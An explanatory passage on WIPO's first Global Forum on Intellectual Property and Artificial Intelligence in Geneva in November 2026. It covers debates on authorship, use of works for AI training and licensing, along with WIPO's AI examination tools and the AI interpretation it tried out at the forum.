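WIPO held its first Global Forum on Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence in Geneva on 9 and 10 November 2026, nine days before it published the record filing figures. Xinhua reported that Tang opened the forum by asking what intellectual property should protect and encourage in the age of AI, how the system could adapt faster, and how creators, AI developers and the public could agree on licences and payment. He wanted human creativity to remain central and suggested measures such as watermarks and licensing models.

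Participants discussed who counts as an author or inventor, the use of protected works to train AI, and the management of intellectual property. They broadly agreed that the system needed a new balance between incentives, competition, access and the public interest. Xinhua's account does not mention rising application numbers or backlogs, so participants seem to have paid little attention to whether offices can handle more applications. Their emphasis on training and licensing is understandable, since those disputes now involve large sums of money.

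*From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure* reports that, outside the forum, WIPO is already developing AI tools for examination and running training programmes. Such tools could matter most to small offices, which cannot afford to build their own and may have only a few examiners to cover every field of technology. WIPO also tried out AI interpretation in seven languages at the forum, warning in its invitation that listeners might notice delays and unnatural intonation.
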